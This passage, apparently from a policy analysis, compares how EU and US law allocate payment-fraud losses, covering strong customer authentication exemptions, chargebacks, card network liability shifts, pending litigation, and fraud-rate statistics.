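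Fraud also counts toward the fraud rate whether or not anyone recovers the money. An acquirer that passes every loss on to its merchants still has a reason to prevent fraud, because it could lose the exemption if its rate is too high. The rate is calculated for each provider rather than each merchant, so fraud at one careless merchant can make the acquirer's other merchants more likely to lose the exemption. I expect acquirers to respond by charging risky merchants more or denying them the exemption.

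If the provider's fraud rate rises above a ceiling, it must immediately tell its national authority and explain how it plans to lower the rate. If the rate stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption in that band. In the example, two quarters at 7 basis points would end the exemption for card payments between €100 and €250. The provider could still exempt payments of up to €100, because the ceiling for those is 13 basis points. It could resume exempting payments in the higher band after one quarter at or below 6 basis points, once it had notified the authority and supplied evidence.

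Because a provider's permissions depend on a fraud rate that it calculates itself, the regulation also requires yearly audits of the provider's method, risk model and reported fraud rates. An external auditor must do the audit in the first year and at least every three years after that.

The fraud ceilings react slowly. Suppose a gang finds a weakness in our provider's risk scoring and steals €90,000 in one day. Fraud for the period would rise from €500,000 to €590,000, a rate of 5.9 basis points, which would not trigger a reporting duty. Only the real-time checks could stop such an attack while it was happening. A ceiling works well for removing permission from a persistently careless provider, but it gives little protection against a sudden failure that affects many payments at once.

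### Who pays when a provider skips the check

PSD2 separates refunding the customer from deciding who finally bears the loss. Under Article 73, the payer's provider must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it. The provider may withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the national authority.

According to the Court of Justice's press release *Payment services* (2026), the court ruled on 15 October 2026 that a bank must first refund a phishing victim even if it considers the customer grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the loss from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence. In the case before the court, a Polish bank's customer who was selling something online followed a fraudster's link and typed her banking login into a copy of the bank's website. The fraudster transferred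 about €700 from her account. She reported it the next day, but the bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent.

That order probably affects who bears the loss in practice. Suing over €700 is rarely worth the trouble for either side, so whichever side holds the money will often keep it.

Article 74 determines who finally bears the loss. The payer may have to bear up to €50 when someone uses a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or other payment instrument, unless the payer couldn't have detected the problem beforehand. A payer who was grossly negligent may have to bear the whole loss. Under the liability shift, a bank that skips SCA gives up both claims against the payer as well as the extra security.

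Article 74 doesn't mention exemptions, but the card networks' rules generally apply the same liability shift to them and charge the loss to whoever asked to skip the check. If a thief bought the €60 shoes, the loss would normally fall like this:

| What happened at checkout | Who normally bears the €60 |
|---|---|
| The thief got through an SCA challenge | The issuer, unless it can recover something from a careless cardholder |
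| The issuer decided to skip SCA | The issuer |
| The acquirer claimed an exemption and the issuer agreed | The acquirer, which usually recovers the money from the shop |

Within the limits of the exemptions, European law works much like a liability regime. The shop's choice of whether to check follows the break-even rule from the previous section. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that orders like this one have a one in 2,000 chance of fraud and that a challenge would stop 80% of it. The challenge would prevent an average loss of 2.4 cents per order. But if it made 2% of honest buyers give up, and the shop lost €12 in profit on each, the shop would lose an average of 24 cents per order by using it, so it should ask for the exemption. For a group of orders where one in 50 is fraudulent, a challenge would prevent an average loss of 96 cents, and the shop should want one.

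The shop and its bank can make that calculation only within limits. They can't use TRA for a €600 coat, however safe the order looks, and they can't use it at all if the acquirer's fraud rate has been above 13 basis points for two quarters. They can't skip the check just because they are willing to pay for losses. In Shavell's terms, the ceilings work as a minimum standard, and liability gives firms a reason to be more careful than the standard requires.

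### What the Payment Services Regulation would change

PSD2's successors are PSD3, a directive on licensing and supervision, and the Payment Services Regulation (PSR), which contains the rules on authentication and fraud. Each member state had to write PSD2 into its own law, but the PSR will apply directly in all of them (PwC client alert, 2026).

The PSR is close to adoption but isn't law yet. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in November 2025. Parliament's economic committee approved the PSR part by 50 votes to 2 on 5 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council then adopted its first-reading position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, as Berryman reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The committee chair had already said she would recommend accepting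 it without amendments.

A parliamentary committee approved the rules on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). If the regulation appears in the EU's Official Journal early in 2027, its measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months later, in the second half of 2028.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from April, keeps the basic requirements of two-element authentication and dynamic linking for remote payments. According to a recital in the PSD3 text, in the Council of the European Union's *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal* (2026), the provider checks authorization and authentication after someone places a payment order, and only then validates the order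 and moves the money.

Several details of SCA would change. Two inherence elements, such as a face and a fingerprint, could be enough if the provider convinces its national authority that they are independent. Providers would have to offer more than one way to authenticate and generally couldn't require customers to own a smartphone. The text also specifically requires SCA when someone remotely adds a card to a phone wallet, raises a spending limit or changes contact details. A thief who could do those things without SCA might not need to defeat the check on any single payment.

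The text also specifies when merchant-initiated payments do not require SCA, and it extends a similar arrangement to bank transfers. A customer could authenticate once to set up an agreement that lets a company request transfers, including ones of varying amounts. The bank could then make them without asking the customer each time. The agreement would have to state how often the payments occur and under what circumstances the amounts can vary.

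The future thresholds are less certain, because the PSR leaves the exemptions to new technical standards. The EBA must submit drafts within a year of the regulation entering into force. It can base exemptions on fraud risk, the amount, how often the payment recurs, the payment channel, and whether the payer is a consumer. For TRA, it must also specify how to divide responsibility for fraud between issuers and acquirers when calculating their fraud rates. The €250 band in the example above may therefore have a different ceiling or no longer exist by the time the new rules apply.

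Transaction monitoring would change the most. The 2018 regulation already requires providers to monitor payments for fraud, mainly so that they can apply SCA and its exemptions properly. Under the Council of the European Union's April text, the payer's provider must monitor each payment before executing it, and the payee's provider must do so before making the money available. If the payer's provider can't show the payer that both providers monitored the payment as required, it must refund the payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

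This rule makes liability depend on a check that the payer never sees. Because its wording isn't limited to unauthorized payments, it could help a customer who authenticated a transfer to a fraudster's account. The PSR has separate refund rules for customers deceived by someone impersonating their bank.

One weakness is that the refund depends on evidence that monitoring took place, not on its quality, so a bank with a poor fraud model and excellent logs might satisfy the wording. How much the rule improves detection will depend heavily on the technical requirements for monitoring, which the EBA also has to write.

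Under the April text, companies that provide technical services for payments could also be liable if they fail to support SCA. They would owe only for direct financial damage, up to the amount of the payment. If a supplier's faulty software prevented authentication of the €60 shoe purchase, the supplier would owe at most €60.

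## How American law makes firms pay for fraud

American law caps what a consumer can lose to a thief and leaves banks, card networks and merchants to divide most of the remaining loss by contract. No federal statute imposes anything like PSD2's general duty to verify payers with two elements. The caps appear in two federal regulations. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards.

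### What a consumer can lose

Under Regulation E, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text, gives these limits for a lost or stolen debit card:

| When the consumer tells the bank | Most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is gone | $50 |
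| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier transfers, plus all later ones until the report |

To charge the consumer more than $50, the bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented the additional losses. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of someone who learns on Monday that a thief has their debit card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer can lose $500. If the thief takes the $600 first and the $100 on Thursday, the consumer can lose only $150, because a prompt report would have prevented only the $100 theft.

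The first two limits don't apply if the thief debited the account without ever having the card or another means of access. The consumer then owes nothing for transfers up to the 60-day mark, but bears the full loss from later ones that a report would have stopped.

A customer's carelessness doesn't raise any of these limits, even if they wrote the PIN on the card. In Europe, by contrast, a grossly negligent payer may have to bear the whole loss. Regulation E therefore gives consumers a strong financial reason to read their statements and report payments they don't recognize, but not to take other precautions. This is sensible, because the customer often knows better than anyone else which payments are wrong.

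Credit cards have a simpler cap. *Special credit card provisions*, a section of Regulation Z published with official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), limits the cardholder's loss to $50, however late the report. For most online fraud the limit is zero, because the issuer can't charge the cardholder if it has no way to identify the user, and the card number and other details printed on the card don't show who is buying. Before charging the cardholder, the issuer must also investigate, and it can't reject a claim merely because the cardholder didn't file a police report.

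Companies get less protection, because a business with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to bear more of the loss. Its employees still keep the ordinary limits.

The card networks promise consumers more than the law requires. Visa's *Zero Liability Policy* requires issuers to replace money lost to unauthorized credit and debit card payments within five business days of hearing about them. It excludes some commercial cards, anonymous prepaid cards and payments that Visa doesn't process. An issuer may also delay or withhold the money if the customer was grossly negligent or reported late, but the federal caps still apply. Benton points out that if a debit card agreement includes the network's promise, Regulation E stops the bank from charging the customer more than the promise allows.

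### How a disputed purchase becomes a chargeback

Suppose a thief uses a stolen credit card number to buy a $60 pair of shoes from an American online shop. The cardholder notices the charge and tells the issuer, which refunds the $60. The issuer wants the money back from the shop.

Under Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024), a shop that receives a dispute through the acquirer can accept the loss or send evidence, but it may lose the dispute if it misses the deadline. If the dispute goes against it, the shop loses the $60, the shoes and the staff time it spent arguing.

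The June 2024 edition of the guidelines gives merchants several ways to contest a remote fraud dispute, including these:

- The shop used 3-D Secure to authenticate the buyer.
- The issuer confirmed that the billing address was correct, the shop sent the shoes to that same address, and someone signed for them.
- The shop asked the issuer to check the three-digit security code, and the issuer approved the payment even though the code was wrong.
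- The cardholder made at least two earlier purchases from the shop, 120 to 365 days before the dispute, and the issuer never reported them as fraud. At least two details must match the disputed order, such as the delivery address and the device, and one of them must identify the device or its internet address.

The last of these helps against customers who deny their own purchases. A customer who has already bought shoes twice using the same laptop and delivery address probably made a third such purchase too.

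A shop can get the issuer's ordinary approval for a card payment within a second and still bear the whole loss from fraud. To pass the loss back, it needs evidence from a particular check or from its own records of the customer. This requirement gives shops a reason to run those checks and keep those records, although no law obliges them to.

### Fines for too much fraud

A chargeback recovers the cost of one bad payment. The networks also fine firms whose overall rate of fraud and disputes is too high. The *Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program Overview* (Visa, 2025) describes a scheme that replaced several older ones in June 2025. For remote payments, Visa adds together each month's fraud reports and disputes, then divides the total by the number of settled payments.

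An acquirer is "above standard" when its ratio reaches 50 basis points and "excessive" when it reaches 70. If the ratio is below 50, Visa looks at the acquirer's individual merchants. In the United States, a merchant is excessive if its ratio is at least 150 basis points and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. The ratio threshold for merchants was 220 basis points until April 2026.

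Visa charges $8 for each dispute or fraud report involving a merchant it classes as "excessive", according to *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program* by the payment processor Checkout.com. Since January 2026, Visa has also charged acquirers it classes as "above standard" $4 for each dispute or fraud report.

A shop with 100,000 online sales a month reaches the threshold at 1,500 reports and disputes. It owes no fine at 1,499, but if the $8 applies to the whole month's total, one more costs it $12,000. A shop near the threshold would be wise to spend far more on preventing that one fraud than the goods are worth.

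The ratio counts payments instead of dollars, so a fraudulent $5 download counts as much as a fraudulent $5,000 watch. The $8 fine is more than the loss on the download. Europe's fraud ceilings for the transaction risk analysis exemption are based on value, and a provider that exceeds them loses permission to skip a check. Visa's scheme, which also applies in Europe, fines firms for the excess and requires them to improve their controls.

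Visa also has thresholds for enumeration, in which criminals run automated guesses at card details through a merchant's checkout. A merchant crosses them if these guesses account for at least 300,000 of its requests for issuer approval and at least 20% of all such requests. Declined requests count, so the merchant has a reason to block the guesses before they reach the issuer.

### Paying for counterfeit cards

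A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a criminal can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so copied data is much less useful. Until October 2015, American issuers usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. The big card networks then moved that loss to whichever side hadn't adopted the chip.

If the customer's real card has a chip, and the shop accepted a counterfeit on a terminal that couldn't read chips, the acquirer bears the loss and normally recovers it from the shop. If the shop read the chip properly, or the issuer never put a chip on the card, the issuer bears it. Issuers had a reason to send out chip cards because they couldn't pass on counterfeit losses without them. Once customers had the cards, shops had a reason to buy terminals that could read the chips.

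Shops could still choose to keep their old terminals. Suppose a new terminal costs $300. A florist with $200,000 of card sales a year and a counterfeit fraud rate of 0.01% would lose only $20 a year by keeping the old one. An electronics shop with $5 million of sales and a fraud rate of 0.2% would lose $10,000 a year, so it should replace its terminals quickly. A statute with one deadline for all shops would have made the florist spend $300 to prevent $20 of fraud a year.

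Counterfeit fraud fell less than the incentive would suggest. Fumiko Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Kansas City Fed, 2026) examines debit cards from larger American banks. From 2015 to 2021, counterfeit fraud fell as a share of in-person spending on networks such as Star and NYCE, but not on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's. From 2021 to 2023, the rate on networks like Visa's and Mastercard's fell by 0.9 basis points, to 8.0. These figures can't show how much counterfeiting there would have been without chips, so they don't prove that the liability shift failed.

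Fraud with lost and stolen cards rose on both types of network between 2015 and 2023. A chip alone doesn't stop a thief who has the real card, but a PIN often does. Visa has a second liability shift for lost and stolen cards, but it applies only if the issuer has set the card to prefer a PIN, so it gives shops no reason to install PIN equipment for chip cards without that setting. Criminals also moved online as in-person payments became more secure, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, a report on debit cards.

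### Paying for online fraud with 3-D Secure

An American online shop doesn't have to use 3-D Secure, but it can escape many fraud losses by doing so. Visa's general rules, which can vary by region, work like this:

| What the shop did | Who normally bears a fraud loss |
|---|---|
| Authenticated the buyer through 3-D Secure | The issuer |
| Tried, but the issuer or cardholder doesn't take part | The issuer |
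| Didn't try | The acquirer, which usually recovers the money from the shop |

The second row gives issuers a reason to join. An issuer that stays out still bears the loss on these purchases but loses the chance to examine them first. Because no American statute requires two elements, the issuer can authenticate the buyer silently, using details such as the device and delivery address, and the shop is still protected.

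This changes the shop's calculation, because shifting a loss to the issuer saves the shop as much as preventing it. If one in 2,000 of its $60 orders is fraudulent, 3-D Secure saves the shop an average of 3 cents per order even if it stops no fraud. As in the European example, that is still far less than the 24 cents per order the shop would lose if challenges drove away 2% of honest buyers, so it should use 3-D Secure only for riskier orders.

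The protection covers only fraud, so the shop can still face chargebacks over goods that never arrive.

### Business transfers and official guidance

Regulation E protects consumers, so a company that loses money from its bank account usually must rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. According to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025), courts ask whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith for the disputed transfer.

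Suppose a criminal steals a firm's banking password and wires $50,000 abroad. If the bank had agreed with the firm to require a second employee's approval but released the money without it, the bank would normally have to refund the firm. If the bank followed a reasonable procedure and the criminal got through anyway, the firm would generally bear the loss, with no $500 cap.

Whether a security procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size and frequency of the firm's usual transfers, and on what similar banks do. A firm that refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to use a weaker one may also have to bear the loss. This gives the bank a reason to offer a strong procedure and the firm a reason to accept it.

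Article 4A is closer to Europe's approach than the card rules are, because who bears the loss depends on whether someone performed a check. But the European regulation describes the check in advance, whereas an American court may decide only after a loss that a bank's procedure was too weak. Banks can't be sure which procedures a court will accept, and this kind of uncertainty can make firms too careful or not careful enough.

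Bank supervisors reduce that uncertainty. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a joint body of American bank regulators, issued guidance on authentication in 2005 and updated it in 2011 and 2021. The 2021 version recommends multi-factor authentication, or controls of similar strength, where a bank's risk assessment shows that a single factor isn't enough. It also recommends several layers of security in case one fails. Examiners can ask banks how they manage these risks, and courts have considered the guidance when judging a bank's procedures, although it isn't a statute and doesn't prescribe a method for every payment.

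A federal rule on debit card fees also rewards fraud prevention directly. The merchant's bank pays the card issuer a fee on each purchase. For larger issuers, the rule caps this fee at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, or 24 cents on a $60 purchase. An issuer that meets federal fraud-prevention standards may receive one cent more.

### The dispute over consumer wires

For decades, courts and regulators generally applied Article 4A to wire transfers even when the customer was a consumer. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, challenged this by suing Citibank over customers' losses to online fraud. If a thief breaks into someone's account and wires out $40,000, which law applies could decide whether the customer loses the full amount or, if they report the theft reasonably promptly, at most $500.

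The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers made "by means of" a wire service. In *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, the CFPB argued that the exclusion covers only the part of the transfer that runs between banks, not the customer's instruction on a website or app. District judge Paul Oetken allowed New York's claim to proceed in January 2025. He agreed with the state that a wire consists of three separate transfers, including the customer's initial instruction, according to the industry news site Payments Dive.

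Oetken reasoned in part that Congress wanted to protect consumers from sophisticated fraud involving technology they may not understand, and that banks are better placed to bear the risk, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025). Six banking groups objected that the industry had built its systems around settled law.

Citibank appealed, arguing that the Act excludes the whole wire. The appeal judges seemed responsive to this argument at the hearing in April 2026, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The court had not ruled by 4 May, when the law firm Cozen O'Connor published *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026).

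### Whether the loss reaches the right firm

Large American debit card issuers spend money to prevent fraud, as we would expect if liability for losses encourages prevention. The Federal Reserve Board found that about 74% of them spent more than one cent per transaction on fraud prevention in 2023, up from 58% in 2021. Among the issuers with the most transactions, prevention made up about a fifth of debit card costs. Liability may not be the only reason, since supervisors also expect banks to control fraud. Issuers' share of debit fraud losses has fallen by about half since 2011, but fraud grew so much that their losses per dollar spent with the cards stayed about the same.

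The networks' rules don't always put the loss on the party that could best prevent it. When a shop skips 3-D Secure, the issuer can approve a fraudulent order and then recover the money through a chargeback. The issuer knows the cardholder's spending history, which the shop can't see, but it has less reason to use that knowledge when somebody else will pay. A small shop can't renegotiate the rules, so it has to accept them or stop taking the cards.

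Moving the loss to the issuer creates a different problem, because the issuer then has reason to decline orders that the shop would accept at its own risk. On a $60 debit purchase, the issuer earns about 24 cents. If it bears the fraud loss, it loses money on average by approving orders with more than about a one in 250 chance of fraud. If the shop bears the loss instead, and paid $48 for the shoes, it earns $12 from an honest buyer and loses $48 to a thief. It therefore gains on average by accepting orders with less than a one in five chance of fraud.

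The issuer's cutoff is so much stricter because the issuer doesn't count the shop's profit. Issuers have other reasons to approve payments, such as keeping customers a refusal would annoy, but an issuer that bears fraud losses and not lost sales will tend to refuse too many honest buyers.

3-D Secure partly solves the information problem, because it sends the shop's details about the order to the issuer before the issuer takes on the risk. It doesn't solve the problem of lost sales. To solve that, the shop and the issuer would have to share the gains from good approvals as well as the losses from bad ones.

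### When the victim sends the money

The consumer caps apply to unauthorized payments, which both regulations define as payments that someone else makes without the customer's authority. A fraudster who tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it to move $2,000 has made an unauthorized transfer. If the fraudster instead persuades the customer to send the $2,000, the customer generally bears the loss, even if the fraudster's story about a "compromised account" is the same in both cases.

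Large losses can also fall outside the protection. In June 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed a lawsuit against Citibank by a Texas man who had fallen for a romance scam on social media. He accused the bank of ignoring warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*).

This weakens the case for relying on liability. A bank that doesn't have to refund these transfers saves little by delaying a suspicious one, even if it can see that dozens of strangers have just sent money to the same new account. The customer has a strong reason to be careful but much less information.

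The biggest current dispute is over Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts that launched in 2017. Its parent company, Early Warning Services, belongs to seven large American banks. James sued the company, alleging that Zelle's failure to adopt important safety features let fraudsters steal more than $1 billion. Some of the alleged losses came from hacked accounts, which Regulation E can cover. Others came from fake sellers and from criminals posing as banks, government offices or utilities, who persuaded users to send the money themselves.

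*Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG's Suit Over 'Rampant' Fraud* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a New York state judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. The judge found that James had sufficiently alleged that Zelle put growth and convenience ahead of safety, and noted that Zelle conceded it still collects and keeps fees from fraudulent transactions. James says Zelle waited until 2023, after federal investigations had begun, to adopt basic safeguards it had proposed four years earlier. Zelle says that reports of fraud and scams have always been exceptionally low and that the claims have no basis in fact or law.

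In 2023, Zelle began requiring its member banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams, but this is only a network rule. The company plans to appeal the July ruling, which allows the lawsuit to continue but doesn't order refunds. For now, an American who sends money to a scammer through a payment app usually has no federal right to get it back from the bank.

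## Fraud rates under each regime and who bore the losses

Fraud takes roughly five times as large a share of spending on American debit cards as on European cards. Europe's compulsory authentication probably explains some of that gap, but less than the totals suggest, because more than half of the gap comes from fraud in physical shops and differences in how often people shop online.

### European card fraud in 2024

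The 2024 fraud rate for cards from the European Economic Area (EEA) was 3.3 basis points overall, but it was 9.1 basis points for remote payments and 0.7 for payments in person. A joint report by the EBA and the European Central Bank found that remote payments made up only 28% of the spending but 83% of the fraud.

Fraud rates varied widely among countries with the same law. The rate was 5.7 basis points for French cards and 1.3 for Polish cards, and France accounted for 37% of EEA card fraud. Given this variation, it would be rash to attribute the whole difference between Europe and America to the law.

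Within the EEA, card payments without strong customer authentication (SCA) had about twice the fraud rate of those with it. This difference doesn't show how much fraud SCA prevents, because banks don't choose at random which payments to authenticate. If a bank exempts its safest payments, the ones it authenticates are riskier to begin with, and the comparison understates SCA's effect. Among bank transfers, this effect is strong enough that transfers with SCA had higher fraud rates than exempt ones, which include transfers between a customer's own accounts.

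France's payment security observatory publishes a finer breakdown. These are the 2025 fraud rates for remote card payments in OSMP's *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* (2026):

| Type of French remote card payment | Fraud (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Exempt from SCA, sent through 3-D Secure | 5.2 |
| Authenticated with SCA | 8.3 |
| Merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) | 22.2 |
| Exempt from SCA, sent outside 3-D Secure | 30.5 |
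| Mail or telephone order | 32.2 |

Payments that skipped the check inside 3-D Secure had less fraud than payments that went through it. Skipping a check can't prevent fraud, so the banks must have been good at choosing which payments to exempt. Exempt payments outside 3-D Secure had almost six times as much fraud. This may be because the issuer sees fewer details about those orders before it decides, or because the shops that use this route sell riskier goods.

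### Why the 17-fold gap isn't the effect of SCA

Card fraud rates were 17 times higher when the merchant's bank was outside the EEA than for domestic payments. In the press release for the joint report, EBA (2025) presented this gap as evidence that SCA works, since the law doesn't require it outside the EEA, but the two kinds of payment also differ in many other ways.

The EBA's other figures help separate the effect of crossing a border from the effect of SCA. About 30% of card fraud by value was domestic and 30% involved merchants' banks outside the EEA, which leaves about 40% for payments to other EEA countries. The fraud rate for all cross-border payments was a little over seven times the domestic rate. These numbers imply that payments to other EEA countries had about five times the domestic fraud rate, although the same SCA rules cover both. They also imply that the fraud rate for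 payments outside the EEA was only about three and a half times the rate for payments to other EEA countries.

Even the smaller ratio reflects more than the effect of SCA. Outside the EEA, payments without SCA had three times the fraud rate of payments with it, but even those with SCA had much more fraud than payments inside the EEA. The EBA also suspects that banks and other firms cooperate too little across borders. Criminals with stolen card numbers can choose where to use them, so they look for shops with weak checks. If every country required SCA, some of that fraud would disappear and some would move to the next easiest target.

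### Fraud by reason for skipping the check

The EBA also breaks down remote card fraud by the reason for skipping SCA. The figures below are in basis points, and the average for all remote card payments in 2024 was 9.1.

| Reason for skipping SCA | Second half of 2022 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted beneficiary | 19 | 2 |
| Secure corporate process | Under 1 | 2 |
| Transaction risk analysis (TRA) | 11 | 8 |
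| Low value | 9 | 11 |
| Merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) | 16 | 12 |
| Recurring payment | 13 | 13 |
| Other | 14 | 16 |

Payments under the TRA exemption had slightly less fraud than the average remote payment. TRA was the most common exemption, covering 29% of remote card payments made without SCA in 2024. Banks can evidently identify a large group of payments that are about as safe as the rest even without interrupting the buyer.

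Payments to trusted beneficiaries, merchant-initiated transactions and recurring payments all rely on a standing permission from the payer. An owner who sets up an AI agent to make purchases would often be giving a similar permission.

Permissions that fixed the amount did not have a lower fraud rate. Recurring payments, which must always be for the same amount, lost 13 basis points to fraud, while merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which can vary, lost 12. Fixing the amount limits the size of each payment, but it doesn't stop a criminal from setting up the agreement or a customer from reporting a forgotten subscription as fraud.

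The evidence for restricting payments to a list of payees is mixed. Payments under the trusted-beneficiary exemption had a fraud rate of only 2 basis points, but the rate was 19 basis points two years earlier under the same rules. Among bank transfers, payments to trusted beneficiaries had more fraud than the average transfer, perhaps because scammers persuade victims to add them to the list. How well a list protects against fraud depends on how well new payees are checked.

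The table doesn't show which restriction causes which fraud rate, because different shops and customers use different exemptions. Some of the labels may also be wrong. Banks put 26% of remote card payments without SCA in the "other" category, and the EBA thinks this share is high enough to investigate whether they applied the rules correctly.

### American debit card fraud

The Federal Reserve Board found that fraud losses on American debit cards rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023. Almost all of the increase came by 2021, when the rate was 17.5. The figures cover banks with more than $10 billion in assets and exclude credit cards and cash withdrawals.

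Prepaid cards push the total up. Fraud losses on them were 312.6 basis points, or more than 3% of spending, mostly from lost and stolen cards. Losses on ordinary debit cards were 17.9 basis points on dual-message networks, such as Visa's and Mastercard's, and 6.7 on single-message networks, such as Star and NYCE, which traditionally checked a PIN. Weighted by spending, these two rates average about 15 basis points, which is a fairer comparison with Europe's 3.3.

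Smaller banks may have higher fraud rates. According to a 2025 Kansas City Fed briefing, an industry study that weighted participating banks equally, regardless of size, found that remote debit fraud rose from 26.1 basis points in 2019 to 41.6 in 2023.

Fumiko Hayashi, an economist there, compared American fraud with fraud elsewhere. Her method divides the value of fraud by the value of payments, separately for remote and in-person payments. On dual-message networks, remote fraud was 12.52 basis points of all spending in 2023, and 61.9% of spending was remote, so the remote fraud rate was about 20.2 basis points. The same calculation for single-message networks gives 23.0 basis points. It assumes that the large banks' customers split their spending between in-person and remote purchases in the same proportions as everyone else.

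The other rates in this table come from Hayashi's February 2026 briefing for the Kansas City Fed:

| Cards, 2023 | In-person fraud (basis points) | Remote fraud (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| US debit, dual-message networks | 14.2 | 20.2 |
| US debit, single-message networks | 5.1 | 23.0 |
| Australia, debit and credit | 1.0 | 19.2 |
| EEA, debit and credit | 0.7 | 10.3 |

The American remote fraud rate was about twice the European rate and barely above the Australian one. The American in-person rate was 7 to 20 times the European rate, depending on the network, a gap that strong customer authentication (SCA) for online shopping can't explain.

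### Splitting the gap into its parts

Ordinary American debit cards lost about 15 basis points to fraud in 2023. By a rough calculation, that would fall to about 10 if in-person fraud fell to the European rate and nothing else changed, and to just over 5 if remote fraud did too. The remaining gap of 2 basis points with Europe comes from Americans' greater use of remote payments, which made up 48% of American debit spending but only about a quarter of European card spending.

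About 40% of the gap between American and European card fraud rates comes from in-person fraud, 40% from remote fraud and 20% from Americans' heavier use of remote payments. The split depends on the order of the steps in the calculation. The calculation also compares American debit cards with all European cards, so the result might change if American credit cards had a very different fraud rate.

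The in-person fraud gap predates SCA. Hayashi (2019) found that the United States had much more in-person fraud than Australia, France or the United Kingdom, even after American banks had moved to chip cards. American cards still have magnetic stripes, and many purchases don't require a PIN.

The two types of American debit network operate under the same federal rules, but single-message networks, which have traditionally checked PINs, have about a third as much in-person fraud as the others. Their advantage disappears online, where many of their payments don't use a PIN, though they carried only 5% of remote debit spending. Other differences between the networks could also matter, but PINs appear to prevent a lot of fraud whether or not the law requires them. This is evidence for checking before payment, though not for the European law.

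### Who paid for card fraud

The EBA and the Federal Reserve Board both report how losses were divided among the parties. In the European data, "others" includes the merchant's bank. The figures in the column without prepaid cards are averages across the two network types, weighted by spending as before.

| Who bore the loss | US debit, 2023 | US debit without prepaid cards, 2023 | EEA cards, 2024 |
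|---|---|---|---|
| Cardholders | 21.8% | About 15% | 38% |
| Card issuers | 28.3% | About 24% | About 34% |
| Merchants (US) or others (EEA) | 49.9% | About 61% | About 28% |

European cardholders bore a larger share of fraud losses than American cardholders, but on average they lost less relative to their spending because the overall fraud rate was much lower. Their 38% share of losses comes to about 1.3 basis points of card spending. American cardholders lost about 2.2 basis points on ordinary debit cards, and 3.8 with prepaid cards included.

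The 38% is still surprising, since PSD2 usually limits a payer's loss to €50. The EBA suggests that some countries interpret "authorization" and "gross negligence" in ways that make customers pay more often. In Ireland, banks and other providers bore over 80% of card losses, while in Slovakia and Hungary customers bore most of them. These countries all apply the same directive, so how banks and courts handle claims may matter as much as the liability rule.

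American shares have also changed a lot. In 2011, issuers bore 59.8% of debit fraud losses, merchants 38.3% and cardholders less than 2%. The merchants' share grew largely because more spending moved online, where they usually bear the loss. The cardholders' share also grew, although neither regulators nor the networks changed their consumer protection rules between 2011 and 2021. The cause is unknown, but Hayashi suggests that issuers may have become stricter about refunds or customers slower to report fraud.

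Her figures also show a weakness in the American incentives. Issuers decide whether to approve each payment, but they bore almost none of the rise in fraud losses per dollar spent. On dual-message networks, issuers' losses from remote fraud stayed at about 4 basis points of remote spending from 2011 to 2021, while merchants' losses rose from 10.0 to 13.4 basis points.

*Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that after the move to chip cards, issuers' in-person fraud losses on dual-message networks fell relative to spending, while those of merchants and cardholders rose. The overall in-person fraud rate on those networks also rose, so the new rules did more to shift losses between parties than to reduce them.

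### When the real customer approves the payment

SCA does little when a criminal persuades the real customer to pay. In Europe in 2024, such manipulation made up 74% of bank transfer fraud by value, compared with about 9% of remote card payment fraud.

This kind of fraud is growing quickly. Its share of transfer fraud rose in 2024, while total transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion, nearly twice the value of card fraud. The transfer fraud rate was only about 0.1 basis points, mainly because businesses send such large sums by transfer. It is therefore a poor measure of the danger to a person who receives a call from someone posing as their bank.

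Customers bore roughly 85% of transfer fraud losses, or almost €1.9 billion. Banks applied strong customer authentication (SCA), the legally required check, to 77% of electronic transfers by value, so victims often lost money through payments that had passed it. The EBA thinks that some banks may treat every transfer with SCA as authorized by the customer. A victim who completes the check would then lose the right to a refund.

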